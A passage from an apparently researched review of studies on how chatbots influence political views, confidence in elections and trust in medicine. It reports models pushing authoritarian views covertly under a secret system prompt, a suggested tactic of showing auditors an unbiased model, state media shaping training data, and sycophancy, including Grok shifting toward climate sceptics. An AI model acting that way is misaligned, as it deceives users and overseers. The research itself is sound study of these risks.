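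The margins are wide partly because the judges, which were themselves AI models, missed so much. In the open-ended questionnaires, they caught only 38% of the authoritarian answers (the true positive rate, TPR) and wrongly flagged 3% of the others (the false positive rate, FPR). Einwiller and colleagues correct for this by estimating the true share $p$ from the share the judges flagged, $\hat{p}$:

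$$p = \frac{\hat{p} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

If the judges flag 10% of answers, for example, the corrected estimate is $(0.10 - 0.03)/(0.38 - 0.03)$, or 20%. The correction also magnifies any error in the 10% figure.

Realistic requests are a better guide to what users see than multiple-choice questionnaires. A model's questionnaire answers didn't predict how it handled realistic requests (the correlation was 0.01), so reports of a chatbot's authoritarian "attitudes" may be a very poor guide to its behaviour. The figure of 1–7.7% covers only requests about political issues, so the share across all conversations is presumably far lower. It also includes responses that showed only uncritical attachment to tradition, which many committed democrats share.

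More worryingly, when the researchers wrote a system prompt telling the models to push authoritarian views secretly, all but Claude Haiku 4.5 and YandexGPT 5 of the 17 became more authoritarian, and the effect on realistic requests was very large. Any business, party or government that builds a chatbot on someone else's model can write such a prompt, and a low rate under normal conditions does not protect against it. As with conspiracy theories, protection depends on what the model's developer has built into it.

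Auditors might miss an operator who did this. Einwiller and colleagues point out that a company could give an unbiased model to anyone who looked like an auditor and a biased one to everyone else, though they have seen no evidence of it.

### Governments that shape what models read

A government can influence an AI company's models without controlling the company, by publishing large amounts of its own text online that the company later trains on. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *State media control influences large language models* that this is already happening, and traced how it could work in China.

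They searched a large public collection of training text for wording from news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million Chinese-language documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. That is about 41 times the number that came from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%. Commercial models also completed distinctive phrases from this material 3–10% of the time, which suggests that their developers had trained them on it.

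Next, the team further trained a small open model on different kinds of Chinese text. After training on 6,400 articles scripted by the government, the model's answers to Chinese-language questions about China were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Unscripted state-controlled articles on similar topics had a weaker effect. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, while the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country.

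Commercial models behave as one would expect if the same thing had happened to them. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions asked in Chinese and in English, without knowing which was which. They rated the answer to the Chinese question as more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. They showed no preference when the questions weren't about China. The models in the paper are old now, but Waight and colleagues report replicating this result with the newest models at the time of publication.

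The pattern extends beyond China. Waight and colleagues looked at 37 countries whose main language has few speakers elsewhere. Where the press was less free, models gave answers more favourable to the government in the local language than in English. This comparison alone can't establish the cause, since countries with a controlled press differ from others in many other ways. The training experiment makes the explanation much more plausible. But it used a small model, and nobody outside the companies knows how closely it resembles commercial training.

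Chatbots that search the web can draw on state media even if they weren't trained on it. Carragher (2026), in *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, found that AI systems tend to favour a country's state-controlled outlets in their citations when asked in that country's language. The citations are also 1.23 to 2.08 times as concentrated as ordinary web traffic, depending on the system, so a few outlets have more influence over the answers than their readership would suggest.

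This is the best evidence of a consistent push in an undemocratic direction. The push mostly affects people who ask in the language of a country where the government already controls the press. They may have heard the government's claims before, but they know who publishes the state newspaper. A chatbot can repeat the same claims in a neutral tone without showing where they came from.

Filtering out official websites wouldn't solve the problem, because only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, and the rest had spread across the internet. A developer could make a chatbot answer every question in English and translate the result, but Waight and colleagues think this would hide the influence without removing it. CSIS's *Will LLMs Help or Hinder the Democratic Process?* recommends more support for independent media in authoritarian countries and local languages,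 so that models have other sources to learn from. State media have an advantage here because their articles are often free to read, while good newspapers charge.

Health agencies can use the same route. In a smaller study of vaccine schedules in more than 59 countries, Waight and colleagues found strong signs that public health communication also influences models. An agency that publishes clear, consistent advice where anyone can copy it may well be improving the answers that parents like Ruth get.

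### Campaigns and the pages chatbots cite

In 2026, American campaigns began trying to influence chatbots' answers, much as they had long tried to influence search results. The Straits Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026) describes Dustin Lloyd, a Democratic primary candidate for Missouri's state legislature, who found that chatbots gave only basic facts about him. He then added a question-and-answer page to his campaign website. The chatbots' later answers about him connected his personal history to his policies.

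Run for Something, a liberal-leaning group that recruits candidates, built a system called CampSight for this kind of work. Its chief technology officer, Jordan Haines, said in Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) that candidates have "an immense amount of control, more control than they realize". Haines has a product to promote, and others are less sure. The president of American Bridge 21st Century, a liberal group also trying to influence chatbots, told NOTUS that nobody had written the playbook yet. A firm called Visigent proposed creating hundreds of policy pages for Mike Minogue, a Republican candidate in Massachusetts, and checking his online profile against chatbots' answers. EconoTimes' *Visigent Proposal Targets AI Chatbot Answers in Massachusetts Race* (2026) reports that it isn't clear whether his campaign adopted the plan.

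Lloyd's page doesn't threaten democracy, because it gave voters better answers and anyone could see who had written it. The harm comes when authors hide who they are. SEJ's *‘Pink Slime’ Is Infecting AI Chatbots Ahead of the Midterms* (2026) points to partisan websites, disguised as independent local news, that have shaped chatbots' answers about important races. A reader who visited such a site might notice something wrong, but is less likely to notice when a chatbot summarises it in two sentences.

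The answers about Lloyd were probably easy to change because so little had been written about him. Waight and colleagues expect a source to have the most influence when it supplies a large share of the material and repeats its main ideas in consistent wording. By that reasoning, a few dozen planted pages would do little to change a model's answers about whether the measles vaccine works, because decades of research cover that question. They could have much more effect on answers about a rumour that started last week, especially if a swarm of AI accounts repeated it. New claims about a vaccine recall or a local vote count are therefore more likely targets.

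Chatbots can also cite other AI systems. Grokipedia is an encyclopedia written by xAI's model, and AI systems had cited it about 356,000 times by March 2026. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compared Grokipedia's biographies of 1,614 American politicians with Wikipedia's, using a classifier that estimates whether a sentence's author supports conservatives or liberals. Grokipedia's biography read as more conservative than Wikipedia's for about nine in ten Republicans, but for only about half of Democrats.

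Koch and Posztos found a better explanation for this than favouritism towards Republicans. Among politicians with voting records in Congress, Grokipedia made the most liberal sound more liberal and the most conservative sound more conservative. There was no clear extra shift for Republicans in races where Musk's political action committee had spent money. The model may describe each politician as their supporters would. However, the classifier can't reliably separate taking someone's side from describing their positions, so some of the effect may come from Grokipedia describing those positions in more detail.

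### Slant that nobody intended

Even accurate answers to neutral questions can shift opinions slightly. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment by Daniel Karell and colleagues with 1,912 Americans. Participants read short accounts of two little-known events, the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and student protests in 1968. Some read Wikipedia's version, and others read summaries that GPT-4o had written in response to a plain request. The summaries differed in framing, tone and emphasis, but the researchers made sure that all of them were factually accurate.

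Participants then answered questions about labour strikes and the use of school curricula to advance social justice, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). Those who had read Wikipedia's text averaged 3.47, and those who had read GPT-4o's averaged 3.57. The 0.1-point difference is about a fifth of the shift that Velez and colleagues found after one openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income, though the questions were different. Karell expected no effect, and thinks one appeared only because people had no fixed opinions about the events. He doubts that summaries of the September 11 attacks would have had the same effect.

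Even a slant this small could move public opinion if it reaches many readers, as Summerfield and colleagues warned, and its effect might add up if the same person reads many summaries. But this slant was towards sympathy for strikers and student protesters, which poses little threat to democracy. A slant that made every election sound suspicious would be a threat, but there is no evidence that ordinary chatbots have such a slant.

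Sycophancy instead pushes each user towards what they already think. Timoneda's main experiment measured this in 7,500 scripted conversations with six AI systems. On abortion, GPT-5.5's answers averaged 8.40 out of 10 for strongly liberal users and 4.82 for strongly conservative ones. All six systems moved towards the user's opinion when the topic was pineapple on pizza. They can all flatter users, but on serious topics something in their training or instructions limits this to varying degrees.

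On settled science, most of the chatbots changed their answers little to suit the user's views. The systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral gave people who strongly doubted climate change almost the same answers as people who strongly accepted the evidence, within 0.2 points on a 10-point scale. Google's Gemma declined to take a position in nearly half of its answers to the doubters, but it didn't side with them. Grok's answers did shift towards the sceptics' view. They averaged 9.64, close to the scientific consensus at 10, when users revealed nothing about themselves, but only 6.78 for strong sceptics. In about a quarter of its answers to sceptics, Grok called the warming mostly natural and the threat exaggerated. A further check on vaccine safety suggested that the pattern isn't limited to climate change.

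If Ruth asked one of these systems outright whether vaccines are safe, it would therefore probably give her a sound answer. But she describes her worries instead, and systems can be more accommodating when users do that. DeepSeek and Mistral declined to answer about three-quarters of the direct questions about abortion, but their replies had already moved steadily towards the user's views while the user was still explaining them. Nobody has shown that the same happens with vaccines, and an audit limited to direct questions wouldn't detect it.

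Sycophancy can't easily create distrust in people who have none, and in principle it should also make trusting people more trusting. But the added trust may not offset the added distrust, because a mother who already follows her doctor's advice can't become much more trusting, while one with a few doubts could end up refusing every vaccine.

One remedy is for developers to avoid personalised responses on politics, as Cen, who worked on a study of 16 million chatbot answers about elections, suggested to Fortune (2025). A chatbot could begin with a fairly generic answer and let the user explore from there.

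### Warning users

Developers can make a model harder to misuse by requiring it to argue truthfully, and a short warning like the one Orchinik and Rand tested can make users harder to persuade. But the wording of the warning seems to matter. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT tried to change their minds while staying truthful. Before the conversation, some participants read that AI systems may be biased and should be treated as helpful tools, not as definitive sources. This warning made no detectable difference. Others read that ChatGPT's training data was skewed against their own party, and some of them also saw a photo of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician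 from the other side.

| Message before the conversation | Drop in the mistaken belief (0–4 scale) | Loss of persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 points | – |
| Training data skewed against your party | 0.93 points | 23% |
| The same, plus Altman's political ties | 0.86 points | 28% |

The stronger message also reduced the share of people who completely reversed their view, from 34.4% to 22.1%. People who received it stayed engaged and wrote and argued more, as people often do when they think they are talking to the other side. The effect was similar for Democrats and Republicans.

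A warning that makes people resist a manipulative chatbot can also make them resist an accurate one, like the chatbot in this trial, which was correcting people's mistakes. Politicians have good reason to exploit this. Trump has repeatedly called AI "woke", and some on the left have called for a boycott of ChatGPT. If enough people come to see chatbots as partisan, chatbots will be less able to undermine or restore trust in vaccines.

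Even the stronger message reduced persuasion by only slightly more than a quarter. The most useful warning would help people resist false claims while leaving them open to true ones, but DiGiuseppe and Robison didn't design their messages to do that.

### What laws and companies require

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Companies that break it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

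A chatbot that secretly told parents lies about vaccines might well fall under this ban, since a child could get measles as a result. Ruth's chatbot probably wouldn't, because its answers were mostly accurate but poorly emphasized, and nobody had set out to mislead her. The ban would be even harder to apply to a gradual loss of trust in health agencies or elections, since a regulator would have to link that loss to particular decisions and significant harm. The Act also has rules for general-purpose models, but Timoneda notes that these concern transparency and systemic risk, not political content.

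American law regulates little of this. Twenty-nine states have either banned political deepfakes (fake images, video or audio made with AI) or required people to disclose them, but these laws don't affect how chatbots describe candidates (Deseret News, 2026). At the federal level, Trump issued an order against "woke AI" in July 2025, and by December the government was planning to require companies that sell it AI to measure political bias. These measures cover only the AI that the government buys, and they give the party in power some say over what counts as bias. China goes much further and sets a political direction by law, requiring AI-generated content to uphold "core socialist values".

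In the US, voters depended mainly on the companies' own promises during the 2026 midterm elections. Under OpenAI's published rules, its models should not have a political agenda, and Anthropic publishes a score for how even-handedly its models treat opposing positions. xAI has promised political neutrality, and in May 2025 it also promised to publish its system prompts.

Independent tests suggest that the companies only partly kept these promises. In Timoneda's July 2026 audit, GPT-5.5 gave liberals the answer they wanted on abortion and gave strong conservatives a compromise. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35% of its answers to strong conservatives and 3% of its answers to everyone else, although its positions were moderate on average. CSIS cites Forum AI research that found material flaws in 90% of chatbot responses about the midterms. That figure combines factual errors, partisan slant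 and citations of foreign state media, so it doesn't show how many answers would have misled a voter about anything important.

Timoneda proposes that developers publish, with each new release, how often their system answers different kinds of users and how far its answers shift towards those users' views. The test costs little to run, and the scripts are already public.

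## Do conversations with chatbots change support for democracy?

A slanted chatbot harms democracy only if it changes something democracy depends on. Trials measure three kinds of outcome, and news headlines often don't distinguish between them. The most common is which candidate or policy people prefer. Some trials measure confidence in elections and institutions, such as whether people expect officials to count the votes correctly. Very few measure commitment to democratic rule itself, including whether people would accept a strongman, political violence or their own party breaking the rules to stay in power.

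The large effects are almost all on views of candidates and policies. Even Chen and colleagues, who present their work as a way to assess risks to "democratic societies", measured opinions on policies. The trials on confidence in elections mostly tested whether a chatbot could raise it, and they found small effects. Only two trials appear to have measured commitment to democratic rule, and the chatbot didn't argue against democracy in either of them.

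### Democratic norms and political violence

In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), Kim, Seckin and colleagues had 1,983 Americans discuss a political issue with a chatbot that posed as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them. Afterwards, people rated their support, from 0 to 100, for violence by their own side against the other party and for undemocratic practices that would help their side. The chatbot's party and opinions made no meaningful difference to either rating.

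Most of the ratings were below 20, which left little room for improvement. They could have become much worse, but no version of the chatbot clearly worsened them. A more serious limitation is that everyone talked with a chatbot about politics. The team compared one kind of conversation with another, so they would have missed any effect they all shared.

The same conversations did change how people felt about the parties. Beforehand, people rated their own party 47.5 points warmer than the other one, on average. A chatbot that posed as an opponent but agreed with the user narrowed this gap by 5.3 points, compared with an agreeable chatbot from the user's own side. The effect had disappeared when the team surveyed people again at least four weeks later. So people can come to like their opponents more without changing their minds about what their own side should be allowed to do to those opponents.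 They may also come to dislike their opponents more without changing their minds about this, in which case a chatbot that stirs up partisan dislike wouldn't necessarily weaken support for democracy.

A smaller trial, *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026), did find a fall in support for democratic norms. In it, 527 Americans either argued about politics with GPT-5.1 or wrote an essay alone. Among people who defended their own views, those who argued with the chatbot were 0.35 standard deviations less supportive of democratic norms afterward than those who wrote essays. This difference is about as large as the effect of one openly persuasive conversation in the trial by Velez and colleagues.

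This evidence is weak, however. Only 58 people wrote essays, and some of them had to argue against their own views, so the comparison group was tiny. The team tested many outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests. 44% of participants began with the highest possible score, so their scores could fall but not rise. Over two sessions two weeks apart, people who defended their views to the chatbot showed no clear overall change, and people who argued against their own views became slightly more supportive of democratic norms. Still, nobody had designed these conversations to weaken such norms, so the trial would be worth repeating with a much larger comparison group.

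Nobody seems to have run the most direct test, a randomised trial in which a chatbot argues for strongman rule or tells people that elections aren't worth holding. Researchers have ethical reasons to hesitate, but Costello and colleagues did promote conspiracy theories to people and then correct them. A trial on democracy could work the same way. In Scientific American, the cognitive scientist Stephan Lewandowsky asks how to stop people from using prompts alone to turn existing models into antidemocratic persuaders. Einwiller and colleagues found that most models will produce more authoritarian content when a system prompt tells them to, but nobody knows how much that content would change readers' views.

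Audits of extremist content also leave open whether chatbots change users' views. *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop* describes how the research group ISD collected 1,800 replies from ten chatbots to prompts about antisemitism, misogyny and migrants. ISD worries that a private conversation could reinforce a hostile view of the world with nobody there to interrupt, but it measured only the chatbots' replies.

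It is hard to guess how large the effect of an antidemocratic chatbot would be. In 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*, David Rand, who worked on the trials with voters, says Americans changed their views less than Canadians and Poles did because they already knew a lot about their candidates, and the more arguments people have heard, the less a new one persuades them. Most people in democracies have heard democracy praised since school, which might make them hard to persuade, but they may have heard few serious arguments against it. According to inoculation theory in psychology, people resist an attack better if they have already met a weaker version of it, and many people have never had to defend democracy.

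### Confidence in elections

The largest trial on confidence in elections was also based on inoculation theory. In the two weeks before the 2024 US presidential election, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, randomly assigned 5,432 registered voters to receive material from GPT-4o about either false election rumours or an unrelated topic. The election material explained what was wrong with rumours about non-citizens voting or dead people on the voter rolls. Most people got their material from a chatbot, and about one in nine read it as an article. Everyone then read two published articles that made the false claims.

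Belief in the rumours rose by 0.19 points on a 10-point scale among people who received no warning, and fell by 0.13 among those who did. About two-thirds of this difference remained when the team surveyed people again after the election. The warnings also reduced belief by about half a point in rumours they hadn't mentioned, so people seem to have learned more than a few specific facts.

The effect on confidence in the election itself was smaller and didn't last. Before election day, the warnings raised confidence in the national count by 0.16 points out of 10. The rise was largest among Republicans, who started with the least confidence. After the election, the difference was 0.08 points, which could be chance. By then, Donald Trump's victory had raised Republicans' confidence by about a point relative to other voters', several times as much as the warnings had.

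The article reduced belief in rumours about as well as the chatbot did, although the trial had too few readers to detect a small difference. If the article is about as effective, an election office could get much of the benefit by printing it on a leaflet.

Correcting people who already believe in election fraud is harder. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. A chatbot argued against the claim each person had described. In some versions it also appealed to the person's values, but this made no clear difference. People who believed most strongly in fraud changed their views the most.

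The average effect was still small. The conversations lowered people's estimate of the chance that fraud had decided the 2020 election. The drop was about 3 to 4 points out of 100, which left the estimate above 60. Some of the drop may not have come from the evidence. In their second experiment, Hopkins and colleagues included a chatbot that insisted the claim was false without giving any facts. In one analysis, it lowered that estimate by 3.3 points, compared with 2.8 for the chatbot that gave reasons. Only the chatbot that gave reasons made people less sure of the specific claim they had described.

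In the first experiment, the conversations had no clear effect on whether participants expected officials to count the votes fairly in 2024. A person can accept that a particular story about 2020 is false and still expect cheating next time. In a University of Maryland study, *Reducing Conspiratorial Belief in 2020 Election Fraud Using ChatGPT*, most people ended with views indistinguishable from those they started with. A minority whose views changed a lot could still produce an average shift of three points.

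None of these trials tested whether a chatbot could lower confidence in elections. The experiments on conspiracy theories suggest that it could, since promoting a theory worked about as well as arguing against it. More confidence isn't always better, because a chatbot that raised confidence in rigged elections would help the people who rig them. In American elections, there is little evidence of significant fraud, so raising confidence brings people closer to the truth.

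### Who turns out to vote

A campaign can also gain by keeping its rival's supporters from voting. This harms democracy more directly than persuading them to switch sides, because they lose their say altogether. In the US election trial by Lin and colleagues, the model had to win people over to its candidate. It also had to make that candidate's supporters more likely to vote and the opponent's supporters less likely to. 404 Media describes discouraging the opponent's supporters as voter suppression, but its article reports only shifts in candidate preference and gives no figure for turnout.

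Surveys are a poor way to measure turnout. In Hopkins and colleagues' first experiment, people put their chance of voting at 93 out of 100 on average, and at least half said 100. A chatbot can hardly raise answers that high, and some people who say they are certain to vote don't.

Some evidence about ordinary chatbot use comes from *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed UK adults just after the 2024 general election. Most of those who had used chatbots for political information said this had not influenced their voting intentions. Of those who did report an influence, 79% said it had encouraged them to vote. However, people may not know what influenced them, and these chatbots weren't set up to discourage voting.

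A chatbot that did try might succeed. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* that AI can influence people's actions as well as their attitudes. It would also matter less here than elsewhere if the persuasion faded within weeks, since it only has to last until people vote.

### Political knowledge and trust in institutions

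People who consult a chatbot about politics often just want information. Luettgau and colleagues tested this kind of use in a trial of 1,147 UK residents, who researched two of four topics (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19) using either a chatbot or web search. Participants rated their agreement with true and false statements about all four topics before and after their research. On the topics they researched, they came to believe more of the true statements and fewer of the false ones. The gains were similar for both groups, and chatbot users took slightly less time.

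The paper's title says that chatbots did this "as effectively" as web search, which slightly overstates the evidence. The estimated gain from research was 0.26 on the statistical model's scale, and the difference between chatbots and search was between −0.09 and 0.13. Chatbots could therefore have been anywhere from about a third less effective than search to about 50% more effective. The team had decided in advance to treat differences of up to 0.05 as negligible, but the trial wasn't precise enough to rule out larger ones.

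The answer key also has mistakes. One statement it marks as true is that renewables already provide half of the UK's energy. That is roughly right for electricity but far too high for energy as a whole. A chatbot that pointed out the error would have counted as misinforming its user.

Luettgau and colleagues found no detectable difference between chatbots and search in how trust changed. They combined trust in politicians, the media, experts, the internet and AI systems to be accurate about each topic into one score, so someone who lost trust in experts but gained trust in AI could have ended up with the same score. The trial also found no difference in what the paper calls extremism, which it defined as crossing the midpoint of a scale on a policy question. Someone who went from slightly favouring lower immigration to slightly opposing it would count, but someone who moved from moderate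 to extreme on the same side would not. The result is reassuring about sudden reversals of opinion but has little to do with support for violence or authoritarian rule.

In a further trial with 1,711 people, some used a version of GPT-4o instructed to be as sycophantic as possible, and others used one instructed to persuade. Neither version's effects on political knowledge, trust or policy views differed detectably from those of the ordinary version. Differences in set-up could explain why this seems to conflict with the large effects in the persuasion trials. The users were doing research and could ask what they liked, and the persuasive version could use only accurate information. It also argued for a randomly chosen side, so if half the users moved left and half moved right, the average policy view would stay the same. The average could also hide an effect of sycophancy, which reinforces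 opposite views in different people.

### Is the influence legitimate?

Teachers, newspapers and neighbours also change people's political opinions, and few people think that this alone harms democracy. Judging a chatbot's influence therefore requires a standard for good influence. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes using deliberative polls, in which organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing material, have them discuss the issue in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. This standard is attractive because people only have to agree that the process is fair, not on which opinions are right.

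The researchers had 4,088 Americans talk with one of six models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, for about ten minutes. Three-quarters discussed proposals from four earlier deliberative polls, on subjects such as taxes, climate policy, voting rules and how chatbots should behave. The rest talked about travel. Nobody told the models to argue for a side. Among those who discussed the proposals, average opinion across the 65 proposals tended to shift in the same direction as it had in the original polls. This pattern did not appear among those who talked about travel, so it probably came from discussing the issues.

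Deliberation in the original polls also narrowed the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican, by 0.31 points on a 10-point scale. The gap was essentially unchanged after the conversations with chatbots. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that this might be because chatbots tell users what they want to hear more than political opponents do, but they didn't test this explanation.

The benchmark has a basic weakness as a standard of legitimate influence. It compares only the views people end up with, but deliberative polls are legitimate because of how they change people's minds. A chatbot could produce the same average shift by flattering its users or overwhelming them with one-sided claims. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that very different mechanisms can produce similar shifts, and they advise developers against training models to match the polls.

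The benchmark could also penalise good influence. The polls date from 2019 to 2023, and their organisers had to choose what went into the briefings, so a model with newer or better information might rightly lead people to different conclusions. A good match across 65 proposals could also hide a strong push on a single one, such as a regulation that would cost the model's developer money. A match therefore doesn't show that the influence was legitimate, and the benchmark is most useful for finding large mismatches that auditors can investigate.

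### Harm without persuasion

Democracy could also suffer without anyone turning against it, for example if citizens stop judging independently. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet showed why independent judgment matters. Suppose 1,001 voters face a yes-or-no question that has a right answer, and each has a 55% chance of getting it right. If they judge independently, the majority is right about 99.9% of the time, because most of their mistakes cancel out.

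Now suppose 200 of them copy the answer of the same chatbot, which is right 80% of the time. Those 200 are much better informed than before. But when the chatbot is wrong, the other 801 voters give only about 441 right answers on average ($801 \times 0.55$), well short of the 501 needed for a majority. The majority is then wrong almost every time the chatbot is, so the majority's accuracy falls from 99.9% to about 80%.

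Voters were never independent, since they already read the same newspapers and follow the same parties. Many political questions also have no right answer. A chatbot that replaces a worse shared source would be an improvement. But switching between chatbots may not restore much variety, because Hewitt and colleagues found that the six models had very similar effects on people's views. Condorcet's calculation also leaves out the loss of epistemic agency that worries Coeckelbergh.

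The other worry, nearly the opposite, is that chatbots will give everyone different answers and leave citizens without common ground. *AI Pandering* (2026) points out that chatbots, unlike search engines, adapt their replies to what the user has already said. It describes an audit that tested whether ChatGPT and Grok would describe political reality differently to users with different politics, played by other language models. In Timoneda's similar audit, most systems adapted less to the user on climate change than some did on abortion, so chatbots seem less likely to erode agreement on facts than agreement on values.

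Competition for users could make this worse, because a company that wants people to come back has a reason to let its chatbot agree with them. In the trial by Kim and colleagues, people were most satisfied with a chatbot that shared both their party and their opinion. When a chatbot from their own party disagreed with them, they were 0.8 points less satisfied on a five-point scale, and they trusted AI less afterwards than people whose chatbot had agreed with them.

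The best reply to both worries is that chatbots may help people agree on the facts again. Luettgau and colleagues found that people who researched an issue with a chatbot believed more true things about it afterwards. The warnings that Linegar and colleagues tested reduced belief in election rumours among Democrats, Republicans and independents. Few news organisations can still reach all three groups. But chatbots can only help in this way while people on both sides are willing to listen to the same ones, and accusations of partisan bias like those that DiGiuseppe and Robison tested could make people less willing.

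Reducing polarisation isn't always good for democracy. Hruschka and Appel (2026) argue that it is not a reasonable goal when one side's views conflict with a democratic constitution. If two people disagree about whether to hold the next election, a chatbot that moves both towards the middle makes the person who opposes it more democratic, but also weakens the other person's support for holding it.

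## Do conversations with chatbots change trust in science and medicine?

According to Yam, 34% of US adults in June 2026 used chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons, about four times the share who use them for election information. A quarter of adults use them to work out what is causing their symptoms, 22% to learn more about a doctor's diagnosis, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. Kalla's objection about reach is therefore much weaker for medicine.

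Nearly half of these users find the answers extremely or very helpful, but people can find an answer helpful without fully trusting it. Pasquini, Stocking and colleagues (2026) asked about accuracy in an October 2025 survey of 5,111 adults, reported in *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?* Among people who got health information from chatbots, 18% rated it as highly accurate and 23% as not very or not at all accurate. Most of the rest chose "somewhat". Among people who got information from doctors and other health care providers, 65% rated it as highly accurate. The figure was 48% for health websites such as WebMD and 7% for social media.

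So most users find chatbots convenient but are unsure how good the answers are. That doubt gives them some protection against bad answers, but neither survey can show whether using a chatbot has changed anyone's trust in their doctor.

### Three routes to lower trust

A chatbot could lower trust in medicine by giving people false information that they believe, even if it doesn't mention doctors. Suppose a man with cancer reads in a chatbot's answer that ginger works better than chemotherapy. If he believes it, his oncologist, who has never mentioned ginger, starts to look ignorant or dishonest.

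A chatbot could also use mostly accurate claims to argue against the scientific consensus on vaccines or climate change, for example. Someone might instruct it to do this, or it might drift into agreeing with a doubtful user, as Grok did with climate sceptics.

The third route, replacement, works even if every answer is correct. A patient who always asks a chatbot first may come to see it as the authority and check the doctor's advice against it. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) describes this as a challenge to clinicians' epistemic authority (roughly, their standing to be believed because of what they know). It contrasts AI that clinicians use as a tool, like a stethoscope, with AI that outperforms them at their main tasks. The paper is about AI within medical practice, but the same reasoning applies to a chatbot on a patient's phone.

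Better chatbots would reduce the harm from false claims, but they might also lead more people to use them instead of a doctor, because people would have better reasons to prefer them. Whether that is harmful depends partly on how good the doctor is.

### Vaccine chatbots and official leaflets

Most trials of chatbots that discuss vaccines have tested whether they can help. *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 1,297 parents in the US, Canada and the UK. Their children were old enough for the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV) but, as far as the parents knew, hadn't had it. HPV causes cervical and other cancers. At the start, parents put their chance of vaccinating the child within a year at 27 out of 100 on average.

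About a week later, some parents spent at least three minutes chatting with GPT-4o, which was instructed to encourage vaccination and had been given each parent's main reason for hesitating. One version wrote in its usual style, and another kept its replies to three sentences. Other parents spent at least three minutes reading their own country's official HPV material, and a control group got nothing.

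| What parents received | Effect on intention straight afterwards | After 15 days | After 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official material | 0.53 SD | Still higher than control | 0.17 SD |
| Chatbot, usual style | 0.48 SD | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Chatbot, short replies | 0.33 SD | Still higher than control | No clear effect |

These figures look larger than they would with the method used in most of the political trials, because the researchers divided each effect by the spread in answers that remained after accounting for each parent's starting answer. The comparison between the groups is still fair. The official material did at least as well as either chatbot, and its effect lasted longer. Parents found the usual-style chatbot more empathetic than the leaflet and spent over a minute longer with it, but this made no visible difference to their intentions.

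The result fits the idea that chatbots persuade mainly through the amount of information they supply. The leaflets were about 600 to 700 words long. The chatbot with the usual style wrote about 820 words per conversation, and the one with short replies wrote about 370 and had the smallest effect. In the political trials, conversations were clearly more persuasive than a written message, but that message was only 200 words long. Most of the chatbot's advantage may disappear when it is compared with a leaflet of ordinary length, at least when the chat is this short.

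The trial may also slightly overstate how persuasive the chatbots were. In the two chatbot groups, 72 parents opened the survey but left before giving their intention, compared with 20 in the other two groups. The researchers filled in the missing answers with statistical estimates, but parents who quit a chatbot conversation partway through may be the ones it wouldn't have persuaded.

In an earlier American trial that Sehgal and colleagues describe, a GPT-4 chatbot did beat a government brochure. But parents spent much longer with the chatbot than with the brochure, and they gave their answers in the same session.

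Neither the leaflets nor the chatbots led more parents in the three-country trial to report a vaccination within 45 days. That is a short time to book and attend an appointment, and the trial had fewer participants than planned. *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a clearer effect on behaviour in a Chinese trial. The trial randomly assigned 180 school classes, and the parents of girls in half of them could use a purpose-built vaccine chatbot for two weeks. By the end, 7.1% of the 1,294 parents with access had booked or obtained the vaccine for their daughters, compared with 1.8% of the 1,377 parents without it.

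Most of that difference came from bookings, since only 17 girls in the chatbot group had received the vaccine. But most families there pay for it themselves, at US$48 or more per dose, so even a booking means more than a survey answer. The control group got only the usual local promotion of the vaccine, so the study doesn't show whether a good leaflet would have done as well.

All of these chatbots argued for vaccination. A chatbot that argued against it might be about as persuasive, as in the experiments on conspiracy theories. Its users wouldn't necessarily also read a leaflet.

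### Climate scepticism

Researchers have tested whether chatbots can bring people closer to the scientific consensus on climate change, which many of them reject for political reasons. In *Addressing climate change skepticism and inaction using human-AI dialogues*, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) asked people to describe their main reservation about climate change, and 1,947 did. They then randomly assigned some of these people to a conversation with a model that tried to address that reservation. *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI* (2026) summarises the study as finding that the conversations reduced people's specific reservations.

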